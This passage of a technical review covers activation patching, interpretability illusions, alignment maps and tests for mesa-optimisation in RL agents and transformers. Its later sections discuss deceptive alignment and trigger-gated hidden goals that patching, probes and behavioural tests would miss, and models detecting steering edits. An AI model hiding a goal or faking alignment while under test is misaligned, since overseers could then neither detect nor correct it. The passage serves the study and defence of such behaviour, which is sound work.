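Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interaction shrinks when the two inputs are more alike. If the patch changes the component by $\delta_M$ and the change of input would alter everything that bypasses it by $\delta_B$, then

$$I = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B,$$

where $\bar{H}$ measures how sharply the response of later layers curves between the two. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, corrupting and restoring ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). On the name task in the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15. Closely matched inputs therefore make patching easier to interpret, but they can also conceal part of the mechanism. When the second prompt merely swapped the two names, some of the heads that detect the repetition dropped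 out of the top 26.

These interactions limit what single patches can establish. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider an idealised case where the output is a cubic polynomial in the activations of two components, and one component feeds the other through a straight-line relationship. The polynomial has ten coefficients, but patching the components separately can determine only seven combinations of them. With five components, there are 56 coefficients and single patches can determine only 16 combinations. Running more single patches cannot determine the rest.

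They also directly measured the interaction between a Name Mover and an earlier head that influences it, and found it small. They set the Name Mover's output to various values, with and without a change to the earlier head. The interaction was 2.62% of the Name Mover's usual effect in a typical run, and 17.4% at its largest. Because they fixed the Name Mover's output, the test doesn't cover the earlier head's main role in the circuit, which is to change that output.

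To check for backups, an experimenter can ablate components together as well as separately. Testing all 10,296 pairs of 144 heads is feasible, but there are 487,344 triples. Pairwise tests can also miss some relationships. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built a network with known redundant pairs and others that work only in combination. Pairwise interventions recovered the redundant pairs but didn't reliably identify the others. If the experimenter hasn't looked for backups, an ablation with no effect is weak evidence that a policy doesn't use a component to pursue its goal.

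### Patches that open a dormant pathway

A patch can also succeed along a direction that the network doesn't use. Researchers often look for a concept in a direction that combines many activations, and patch only the part of the activations that lies along it. Makelov and colleagues (2024) described an "interpretability illusion" that can result. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Parasite Features* that the illusion requires one direction that distinguishes the inputs but doesn't affect the output, and another that would affect the output but doesn't distinguish the inputs.

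For example, suppose the corridor agent steps right if $y = m + 2q$ is positive and left if it is negative, where $m$ is $-1$ when the red object is on the left and $+1$ when it is on the right. Another activation, $p$, always equals $m$, but no later layer uses it, so it is inert, like the pendulum's energy. The activation $q$ is zero on every natural input. The experimenter takes a corridor with the object on the left and copies in activations from one with the object on the right, but leaves $m$ unchanged.

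| What the experimenter copies | $p$ | $q$ | $y$ | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | −1 | left |
| $p$ | +1 | 0 | −1 | left |
| $q$ | −1 | 0 | −1 | left |
| $p$ and $q$ | +1 | 0 | −1 | left |
| Only the part along the diagonal between $p$ and $q$ | 0 | +1 | +1 | right |

In the last row, the diagonal has direction $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The source activations are $(1, 0)$ and the destination activations are $(-1, 0)$, so their components along $u$ differ by $\sqrt{2}$. Adding $\sqrt{2}\,u = (1, 1)$ to the destination gives $(0, 1)$. The patch has turned a difference in $p$, which doesn't affect the output, into a change in $q$, which the network never changes by itself. The output is exactly what it would be for an object on the right. Someone who searched for the direction with the largest effect would find this one and might conclude that it stores the object's position.

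Copying both activations in full is a useful control. If the diagonal carried the position, copying the whole plane that contains it should also turn the agent around, but it has no effect.

Wu and colleagues replied that a patch isn't misleading just because later layers partly ignore the direction it uses. A network may well write a concept along one direction and later use only part of it. In the corridor example, suppose the activations were $(-1, -1)$ for an object on the left and $(1, 1)$ for one on the right. The network would then write the position along the diagonal, even though the later layers used only $q$. The experimenter can distinguish this case from the original by checking whether $q$ varies in ordinary runs.

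That check isn't always enough. *Parasite Features* shows that a patch can also link two unrelated directions that are both active in ordinary runs. In the language model Pythia-1B, the researchers trained an edit that copied the gender of a sentence's subject, which made the model switch between "is" and "are". The choice between those verbs doesn't depend on gender in English, or in the model's normal behavior. The edit used a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects to push the activations along another direction that controls the verb. The researchers prove that a suitable linear edit exists whenever the first direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and the second reliably steers the output.

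An intervention can also mislead when the concept sounds plausible. In Llama 3.1 8B, researchers found a two-dimensional subspace of the activations that seemed to hold the digit carried in addition. Changing it could turn the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 into 81. But ablating it only lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating random two-dimensional subspaces left accuracy at about 99.1%. Because networks have backup mechanisms, this result alone doesn't prove that the subspace was unused. However, the researchers could also link the direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one to changes in the answer other than 10, which a real carry would not produce.

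They suggest mapping the output for many edited values, then checking where the natural inputs lie. For a genuine feature, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, natural inputs lie in the region that produces the matching output. For the carry, the two groups of inputs differed along one diagonal while the output changed along the other. A direction that appears to represent a policy's goal needs the same check, because it may combine a direction that tracks a feature of the scene with an unrelated one that changes the action.

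### Maps that can fit any algorithm

The edits so far use single activations or linear combinations of them. But a network may store a concept in a more complicated form, which researchers can search for with a learned function called an alignment map. The map converts the activations into new variables, some of which represent the variables of a proposed algorithm. The researchers swap the value of one of these variables between two runs, convert all the variables back into activations, and record how often the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

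Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, a perfect one exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
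4. The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network already solves the task.

The second assumption helps explain why the result holds. If every input produces its own pattern of activations, that pattern identifies the input. A flexible map can use the pattern to determine the values of the algorithm's variables, and then produce edited activations that make the later layers give the required answer. The map would be carrying out the algorithm itself, so its success would provide little evidence about the network.

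Trained maps came close to this in practice. On the name task, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% with language models whose weights were still random. They also fitted the algorithm to trained models too small to learn the task, so a good fit is possible even when the fifth assumption fails. In a small network that judged whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network did the computation. With nonlinear maps, the difference between layers disappeared.

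The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone can learn such a map from limited data, or whether the map will work on new inputs. One of the algorithms tested on the small network never rose much above 50%, even with a nonlinear map. The map's complexity is also somewhat informative. On the name task, simpler maps became sufficient with training, and a linear map came close to perfect only for the fully trained model. A simple map that works on the trained network and fails on an untrained copy is therefore much better evidence than a complicated map that works on both.

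If the search is restricted to linear maps, the theorem's general result no longer applies, but the search could miss concepts that a network stores nonlinearly. Linear maps can also mislead, as the edit that linked gender to verbs shows. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) instead accepts that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but holds that an explanation should also predict what the system does in new situations. If a child compares two pairs of shapes or faces by first judging each pair "same" or "different", the child should also be able to do the same with arrows that point up or down. A map that works only on the inputs used to fit it gives no reason to expect success on new ones.

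For learned objectives, the risk is greatest when someone uses a powerful map to look for a planner or a goal, because they could find one in a policy that has neither. The edits to the mouse and the Sokoban agent carry much less of this risk because they used fixed channels or linear directions.

### Models that notice the edit

A language model might also react to being edited. Lindsey (2025) reported that some Claude models could sometimes detect when researchers had added a concept vector to their activations, and occasionally named the concept. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that production models raised no false alarms in 100 runs without an edit.

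Models can learn to report injected vectors much more reliably. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models to do so and tested them on 121 new concepts. After fine-tuning, the best model detected 95.5% of the vectors, up from 7.9%, and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. None of the seven reported a vector when there wasn't one. One of them, Gemma 2 9B, detected almost no vectors below their original strength but more than 90% at twice their original strength.

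Detecting the vector didn't help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, the fine-tuned versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This was partly because strong steering made the original models incoherent, and garbled replies didn't count as the intended wrong answer.

There is only weak evidence that models can tell when their computation has been edited without special training. Ferrara tested eight open models and asked each whether anything in its computation had changed. Across 11,216 pairs of runs with and without an edit, the answers were no better than guessing (0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In two of the models, a linear probe detected the edit with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy, so those networks did contain information about it. One model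 gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but was less confident in it after an edit, so a model can respond to an edit in ways that its answers don't show.

A model may also report a change to its activations in response to anything unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which an odd prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any edit to its activations. Four open models often reported an edit anyway, even after being told to distinguish edits from the effects of a prompt.

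A model's ability to detect steering matters most in safety tests where developers steer it away from the belief that it is being tested. The usual control, a random vector of the same size, can fail to show that a model recognises meaningful vectors. A fine-tuned Gemma model detected 89% of vectors built like those in its training and none that pointed in a random direction. A better control would add vectors for unrelated concepts, computed in the same way as the vector under test. If steering with the concept "London" causes as much misbehaviour as steering away from the belief, losing the belief is probably not the cause.

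### Controls to run with an edit

Suppose the claim is that the mouse uses eleven channels to locate the cheese, and goes there. The first control is a sham edit, which copies a run's activations back into the same run and should leave the output unchanged. Any difference comes from a programming error or rounding, and real effects have to be clearly larger. Kadu and colleagues measured this noise by repeating their runs in a different order and with a different batch size. All 281 runs on heads from the published circuit showed an interaction more than ten times larger than the noise, but only 111 of 268 runs on control heads did. The researchers therefore made no claim about which group had the larger interaction.

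In same-value resampling, the experimenter copies the channels' activations from a maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place. Even this changed some of the mouse's choices in Mini and colleagues' test, so part of the larger effect they found when copying from mazes with the cheese elsewhere may not be due to the cheese's location.

Random directions of the same length as the real one, called norm-matched directions, show how much of an effect comes from disturbing the network at all. Testing only one is not enough, because a real direction that is no different from the random ones would beat a single random direction half the time, but would beat all of 19 only 1 time in 20. Two vectors of equal length can also do very different amounts of damage, as the random numbers added to the mouse's activations showed. Ferrara recommends matching the random edits by how much they disrupt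 the output instead, though he managed this for only one of his eight models.

To make a dose curve, researchers repeat the edit at a range of strengths, starting from zero. An effect that appears within the range of natural activations is better evidence about normal behaviour than one that appears only at ten times the usual value. Comparisons between two kinds of edit should use the same range of strengths for both. In 105 of 185 runs in Kadu and colleagues' data, patching two components together seemed to have blind spots that single patches lacked. The count fell to 9 when they gave both methods the same range.

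At each strength, the experimenter should also check whether the edit changed abilities it was not supposed to. The mouse should still avoid walking into walls, and a language model should still write coherent text. At the highest strength that Fonseca Rivera and Africa tried, 55% of one original model's answers were incoherent. Counting only the intended wrong answers would have made the model look resistant to steering.

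Even an edit that passes all these controls may have changed where the mouse perceives the cheese to be or how strongly the cheese attracts it. Telling these two changes apart requires a task like the one with grey and green mazes.

The experimenter should write down predictions before collecting the data that will test them, and should use new inputs. Kadu and colleagues did this for the small interaction between the two heads by setting limits on its size after the first experiment, then testing 24 new prompts built from eight sentence templates. The interaction stayed within the limits for every template. They had also required a clear comparison with the control heads, but noise prevented one, so they still describe the result as exploratory.

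An experimenter might predict that writing a false cheese position into the channels will send the mouse there in at least half of 200 new mazes, counting only positions where real cheese would attract it. They might also predict that replacing the channels' activations with those from mazes with cheese in the same position will change the mouse's destination in fewer than 10% of mazes. If the false position attracted the mouse in only 20% of mazes, the experimenter could narrow the claim to positions near the mouse's usual route, but would need another set of mazes to test it.

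## What the interventions show about mesa-optimisation

Even if the edits to the mouse, the Sokoban agent and Leela had passed every control in the previous section, they would show only which activations these networks use. A mesa-optimiser, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, must also search through options by an explicitly represented criterion. If $O$ is the set of options and $C$ is the criterion, a mesa-optimiser chooses

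$$o^* = \arg\max_{o \in O} C(o).$$

An experimenter can look for each part of this formula in a trained network.

### Four tests

| Claim | Intervention that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The network represents alternatives | Weakening the chosen option makes the network switch to another that its activations already contained | The activations only ever contain one option, or a second appears only after the edit |
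| It scores them by a criterion | Changing a feature that the criterion depends on, in one option, changes that option's score | The supposed score follows something else, such as how common the option was in training |
| It acts on the scores | Swapping the scores of two options swaps the choice | The choice stays the same, or random edits change it just as often |
| It competently pursues something else when only the criterion changes | One edit to the criterion redirects the policy in many new situations, and it still avoids obstacles | The edit works only where the experimenter found it, or makes the behaviour incoherent |

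The last two tests are easy to confuse. Suppose the agent from the red-door maze that scores routes by the redness of their end points is in a room with routes to a red key (redness 0.9), a green box (0.2) and a blue door (0.1). It takes the route to the key. Raising the green box's score to 1.0 sends the agent to the box, but only in this room. Replacing redness with blueness in the step that computes the scores sends it to the door here and to blue things in every other room. It still finds its way around the walls, because the search is unchanged.

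Hubinger and colleagues don't include the fourth claim in their definition. But if a network represents its criterion explicitly, researchers should in principle be able to replace the criterion and leave the search intact. An agent that merely steps towards a stored position could not pass this test, even though overwriting the position would send it somewhere else.

### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth proposes using this kind of edit to make an AI safe. Researchers would find the AI's internal concept of what it ought to pursue, such as the user's intention, then find its internal search process and point it at that concept. He calls this "Just Retarget the Search". It rests on the assumptions that the AI has a suitable concept and that training has produced a general-purpose search that can take different targets.

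If both hold, developers can set the objective directly instead of hoping that training instils the right one. They still have to decide what the target should be. Wentworth thinks the plan is not robust enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that developers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while the search was still forming. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* adds that, in practice, the experimenter has to know how the agent would encode the new goal.

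Readers of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* questioned the second assumption. One argued that search is slow compared with heuristics, so a trained network might consider only ten plans, and most of the skill would lie in how it came up with those ten. Changing the criterion would then only select a different plan from a list made for the old goal. Suppose that 1% of the plans the network generates would serve the new goal. The probability that a list of ten contains at least one of them is

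$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 10\%.$$

With 1,000 plans it is almost certain. A real mesa-optimiser that considers few plans could therefore fail the fourth test.

Another reader argued that the chess engine Stockfish's rules of thumb for judging who is winning and its tables of solved endgames would be of little use for maximising its number of pawns. Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination. He added that a general search would call itself to solve subproblems, so only the outermost call needs a new target. The first critic accepted that a trained system could work like this, but still expected most systems to be more specialised.

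The debate suggests following up a failed attempt at retargeting by giving the network more time to plan. If the network has a replaceable criterion but generates plans unsuited to the new goal, it should do better when it has time to generate more plans. The Sokoban agent can gain this time by standing still. If extra time makes no difference, the edit probably didn't change a criterion that the search uses.

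A less ambitious approach is to find an agent's objective without changing it. Its proponents define an objective as the criterion an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to pick actions that lead to its target outcome. This definition is broader than Hubinger and colleagues' because it includes a thermostat's temperature setting. An overseer would look for activations that contain information about a possible target and affect the choice of action. For example, if a policy's objective is to move a mouse to cheese, the layers that choose a direction need the cheese's position but not a red gem's.

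However, the mouse's own position and the walls' positions fit this description just as well as the cheese's position does. An overseer can use these activations to learn what the policy takes into account, but still needs something like the four tests to tell the policy's goal apart from its beliefs about the world.

### The tests applied to three policies

| Test | Maze policy | Sokoban agent | Leela |
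|---|---|---|---|
| Represents alternatives | Not shown: it responds to both the cheese and the corner, but researchers have not found routes to either in its activations | Yes: two routes for one box can be active together, and cutting the weights between them leaves both active | Partly: in some puzzles it holds information about two lines of play, but it may not compare them |
| Scores them by a criterion | Not shown: distances predict where the mouse goes, but researchers have found no activations that score the two targets | Partly: the strength of a route's activations falls when the route hits a wall, but doesn't reflect the route's length | Unclear: some attention heads work out what a future move would achieve, but researchers have not isolated a score for each line |
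| Acts on the scores | Not yet testable: the edits changed a position that the mouse heads for, not a score | Yes: editing the box channels usually changes the next move | Partly: cutting the look-ahead lowers the odds of the right move, but other influences can outweigh it |
| Pursues something else when only the criterion changes | Not shown: a false cheese position can redirect the mouse, but the network treats cheese as it did before | Not shown: the edits changed the agent's plans but not what counts as a good plan | Not shown: steering made the network less cautious but gave it no new aim |

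The last row is the weakest for all three policies, partly because these environments offer few other goals. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, which describes the attempt to steer the Craftax agent, calls retargeting infeasible in Sokoban for this reason. Chess offers more alternatives. An experimenter who found where Leela represents the value of a line could reverse that value's sign. If the network then played random moves, the edit would only have broken it, but if it reliably allowed checkmates several moves ahead, it would be using its look-ahead to lose.

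### Whether the Sokoban agent is a mesa-optimiser

The Sokoban agent is the strongest candidate for a mesa-optimiser. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it settles whether "agentic mesa-optimizers" exist. They list four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of what each action leads to, a rule for what to explore next, and a value function for choosing among the results. They find at least parts of all four in the agent. For example, the weights that extend a route encode some information about where a push will move a box.

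Other evidence suggests that this machinery is fairly general. The agent trained only on small boards, and failed on zig-zag levels more than 15 squares wide because the activations faded along long routes. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the network's memory by 1.2, the agent solved such levels up to 25 squares wide without further training. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a Mini PacMan agent of the same type and in a Sokoban agent with a different architecture.

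It is harder to say whether the agent explicitly represents an objective. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. The agent generates several routes and selects one, but it selects the route that connects soonest and most strongly, which is only loosely a prediction of how good the outcome will be.

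This alone doesn't disqualify the agent. Breadth-first search explores a maze one step at a time in all directions and returns the first route that reaches the exit. It never compares the lengths of two routes, yet it finds the shortest one and is still a search algorithm. Its criterion is whether a square is the exit, and a programmer can replace that check without changing the rest of the algorithm. The Sokoban network has no known equivalent of that separate check, because the weights that start, extend and stop routes together determine what counts as a solution.

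Some of the agent's choices also look arbitrary. When two routes are equally good, slightly uneven weights make the competition between directions favour down over right. Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle's shape, can change its choice of plan for no apparent reason. They also can't explain how it decides when to leave one box and work on another.

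Taufeeque and colleagues consider it harmless that the path channels, unlike the training reward, don't account for route length. One could say that the agent has a mesa-objective that doesn't quite match the training objective, or equally that its preference for short routes is part of how the network works rather than part of any objective it has. The experiments can't distinguish between these descriptions because both predict the same moves.

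The agent counts as a planner in Bush and colleagues' sense. They require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. Their evidence that the agent evaluates plans consists mainly of individual examples. Whether it is also a mesa-optimiser depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented". It qualifies if a criterion spread across many weights is enough, but it has not been shown to qualify if the criterion must be a separate part that could hold a different goal.

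Whether a policy counts as a mesa-optimiser matters less for safety than it might seem. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with systems that push the world in a consistent but unsafe direction, and they acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The CoinRun agent consistently ran past the coin, and nobody has had to assume that it searches to explain this behaviour.

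### Transformers that fit a model to their prompt

Some researchers use "mesa-optimisation" in a quite different sense, to mean that a transformer learns from the examples in a prompt by running an optimisation algorithm in its activations. Von Oswald and colleagues argued in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers* (2023) that transformers can do this, fitting a small temporary model to the examples while the weights stay fixed.

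The simplest case is linear regression. The prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new input $x$, and the network has to predict the matching $y$. A temporary model $\hat{y} = w^\top x$ has the loss

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2.$$

One step of gradient descent from $w = 0$, with step size $\eta$, gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction is therefore

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x).$$

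An attention head can compute the same sum. It adds up a value for each earlier input, weighted by how well that input matches the new one. If the head compares $x_i$ with $x$, uses $\eta y_i$ as the values, and omits the usual softmax, its output is exactly this prediction.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, and $\eta = 0.1$. The head's output is $0.1 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 3$. The correct answer is 6, so one step of gradient descent is not enough. The layer can also subtract the temporary model's predictions from the example targets, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. A second layer then takes another step by applying the same sum to these errors, which adds $0.1 \times (1 \times 3 + 2 \times 6) = 1.5$ and brings the prediction to 4.5. A third layer takes a third step and brings it to 5.25.

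The construction proves that a transformer can work this way. Von Oswald and colleagues also reverse-engineered small transformers they had trained on simple sequences and found gradient-based steps behind the predictions. A frozen-weight experiment could test this directly by changing the second example's $y$ from 4 to 5 in the activations, which should raise the first layer's prediction by $0.1 \times 6 = 0.6$.

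Large language models may not learn from prompts in this way. They use softmax attention, their prompts rarely come as neat pairs of numbers, and they are trained on ordinary text instead of regression problems. They could also do well by recognising a familiar task from the examples without fitting anything. Their answers often depend on the order of the examples, whereas the sum above is the same in any order. This suggests that they compute something else, although later layers in a model that processes text from left to right could also introduce some dependence on order. Similar answers would not prove that a model computes this sum, because different algorithms can give the same predictions on easy examples.

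Even in the small transformers, the criterion measures how well a temporary model fits the prompt. It ranks values of $w$ rather than states of the world, and nothing in the calculation makes the network prefer prompts that are easier to fit or act to bring them about. The network does not keep $w$ after the prompt is gone. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise don't regard this as agentic behaviour. An agent could use such a calculation to learn about its surroundings, but its goal would have to come from somewhere else.

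The example also fits the four tests imperfectly. Gradient descent improves one candidate step by step rather than comparing a list of alternatives. The network above computes the direction that reduces the loss, but never the loss itself. To minimise the absolute error instead of the squared error, it would have to replace each error with its sign, which would require changing what the layers do, not just overwriting a stored target.

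### Three views of what a goal is

People who agree on every experimental result may still disagree about whether a policy has a goal. On one view, a goal is a criterion that the network represents and uses. If so, experimenters should be able to find the criterion and redirect the policy in many situations with a single edit to it. None of the game agents has yet shown this clearly. The robot model OpenVLA comes closer, since a fixed vector taken from other episodes often made it do a different task. But developers had trained it to follow whichever task the instruction named, so it already had a way to represent different goals.

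The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that describing a system as having beliefs and goals is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. Describing the CoinRun agent this way can help predict that it will keep moving right, but not what an experimenter will find inside the network. The description is therefore still justified if no edit can isolate a goal, as long as it helps to predict what the agent does.

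In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard use Dennett's view to criticise attempts to measure goals. Several descriptions can be equally valid if each predicts well, so in their view a score for goal-directedness measures how well a framework fits a system, and not a property of the system itself. They also raise three problems for anyone looking for a goal:

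- A goal can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger.
- Different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour, so what an experimenter learns about one network may not apply to another.
- Part of a goal may lie outside the agent. A mouse can search for cheese while representing only "something yellow".

Experimenters can reduce the first problem by offering the mouse another food, or the same cheese when it isn't hungry, but they can't test every distinction. The second is a good reason to repeat experiments on several networks, as Taufeeque and colleagues did. The third is close to what happened in the red-door maze. An experimenter who finds "something yellow" in the activations has learned how the mouse will behave when yellow no longer indicates cheese, which is the case that matters for goal misgeneralisation.

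Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor nonlinear probes did better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. It seems safer to conclude only that these probes couldn't identify the task from raw weights. Raw weights are a difficult input for any probe, because swapping two hidden units changes the list of weights without changing the network's output. The studies in the earlier sections used activations instead, and tested what they found by intervening. Running each network on examples from both tasks might also have revealed which one it had learned.

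They instead recommend observing agents in realistic simulations with other agents, without assuming that an internal goal causes each agent's behaviour. This could reveal dangerous behaviour that tests of a single agent would miss. But a simulation can't show what an agent would do in situations that aren't simulated.

A third view is that a policy is a bundle of tendencies, which some researchers call "shards", each active in certain contexts. If so, edits should work in some situations and not others, experimenters should be able to strengthen or weaken one tendency without changing the rest, and there should be no single place to write in a new goal.

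Many of the results fit this prediction. The mouse is drawn to cheese mainly when the cheese is near. In the model trained to please its graders, the habit of mentioning chocolate remained partly separate from the model's general objective. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* transplanted two sets of fine-tuned weights into the Craftax agent at once, and the agent mostly pursued both of the corresponding goals. The weights for hunting zombies overlapped with those for hunting skeletons, as expected if the two goals share skills.

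However, a single criterion can produce behaviour that depends on context. A person who wants to get home quickly takes the bus when it rains and walks when it doesn't. To tell the two views apart, an experimenter could find an edit in one context and apply it in others that require different actions. If the edit changed a shared criterion, the agent should find actions that suit the new goal in each context. If it changed one tendency, it should have little effect where that tendency is normally inactive. A policy may also combine the two, using search for part of the task and fixed habits for the rest, as Leela seems to.

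### What it means to find no goal

When a search for a goal finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how often the method would have found a goal that was there. Let $p$ be the probability that a policy has a certain goal before the test, and $d$ the probability that the test detects it if it exists. If the test never raises false alarms, then

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

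If the probability that a policy has a learned goal starts at 50%, a test that detects 90% of such goals lowers it to 9% when it finds nothing. A test that detects 22%, the average for the automated auditor on the hardest planted behaviours in AuditBench, lowers it only to 44%. Researchers estimate the detection rate $d$ mainly by planting objectives, but the estimate may be too high for goals that nobody planted, which may leave fainter traces.

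Work on the Sokoban agent shows how such a result can be overturned. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no evidence that the agent held several plans at once. A year later, some of the same researchers examined individual channels instead of using probes, and saw two routes competing.

Probes can miss information even when it is easy to find by other means. In the network that plays Heist, a probe on the whole first layer identified the agent's current target only 20% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Yet *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that several individual channels in that layer detected particular objects with over 90% accuracy. The main pattern in this network was a change in activation levels during an episode. Plotting simple averages over time revealed it, but probes and sparse autoencoders did not.

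Failing to find a goal is also evidence only against the kind of goal that the experimenter looked for. *Searching for Search* argues that nobody knows exactly what "search" is, and that search algorithms are probably far more varied than the usual examples. For example, an experimenter who looks for a list of scored plans would miss breadth-first search.

A policy that conceals its goal is even harder to test. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes deceptive alignment, in which a model has its own objective, understands that it is being trained, and behaves as if it were aligned so that training won't change that objective. Both hypotheses then predict good behaviour in a test. If the model always recognises tests, $d$ is zero for any purely behavioural test, and the result leaves a probability of 50% unchanged.

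Interventions on activations may do better, because such a model would be using its objective during the test to decide to behave well. Removing the objective might have no visible effect, since the model would still behave well without it. A more informative test would be to change the model's belief that it is in training, by steering or by fine-tuning copies on false documents, and see whether its behaviour gets worse.

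A goal that is inactive during tests is harder to find. Suppose a network pursues a bad goal only when a trigger $t$ is present, so that the goal's contribution to the output is $g = t \cdot b$, where $b$ encodes which action would serve the goal. If $t = 0$ on every test input, then $g = 0$ on all of them, and neither patching $b$ from one test input to another nor ablating it changes the output. A probe might still read $b$, but it would look like unused information, such as the pendulum's energy. Only an experimenter who happened to set $t$ to 1, in the input or in the activations, would see the effect.

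A failed search is more convincing when the experimenter can also explain the policy's behaviour without the suspected goal. If a known mechanism accounts for nearly all of a policy's choices across a wide range of inputs, there is less left for a hidden goal to explain. But even the detailed account of the Sokoban network, which has only about 1.3 million parameters, leaves about a fifth of the network's channels unexplained.
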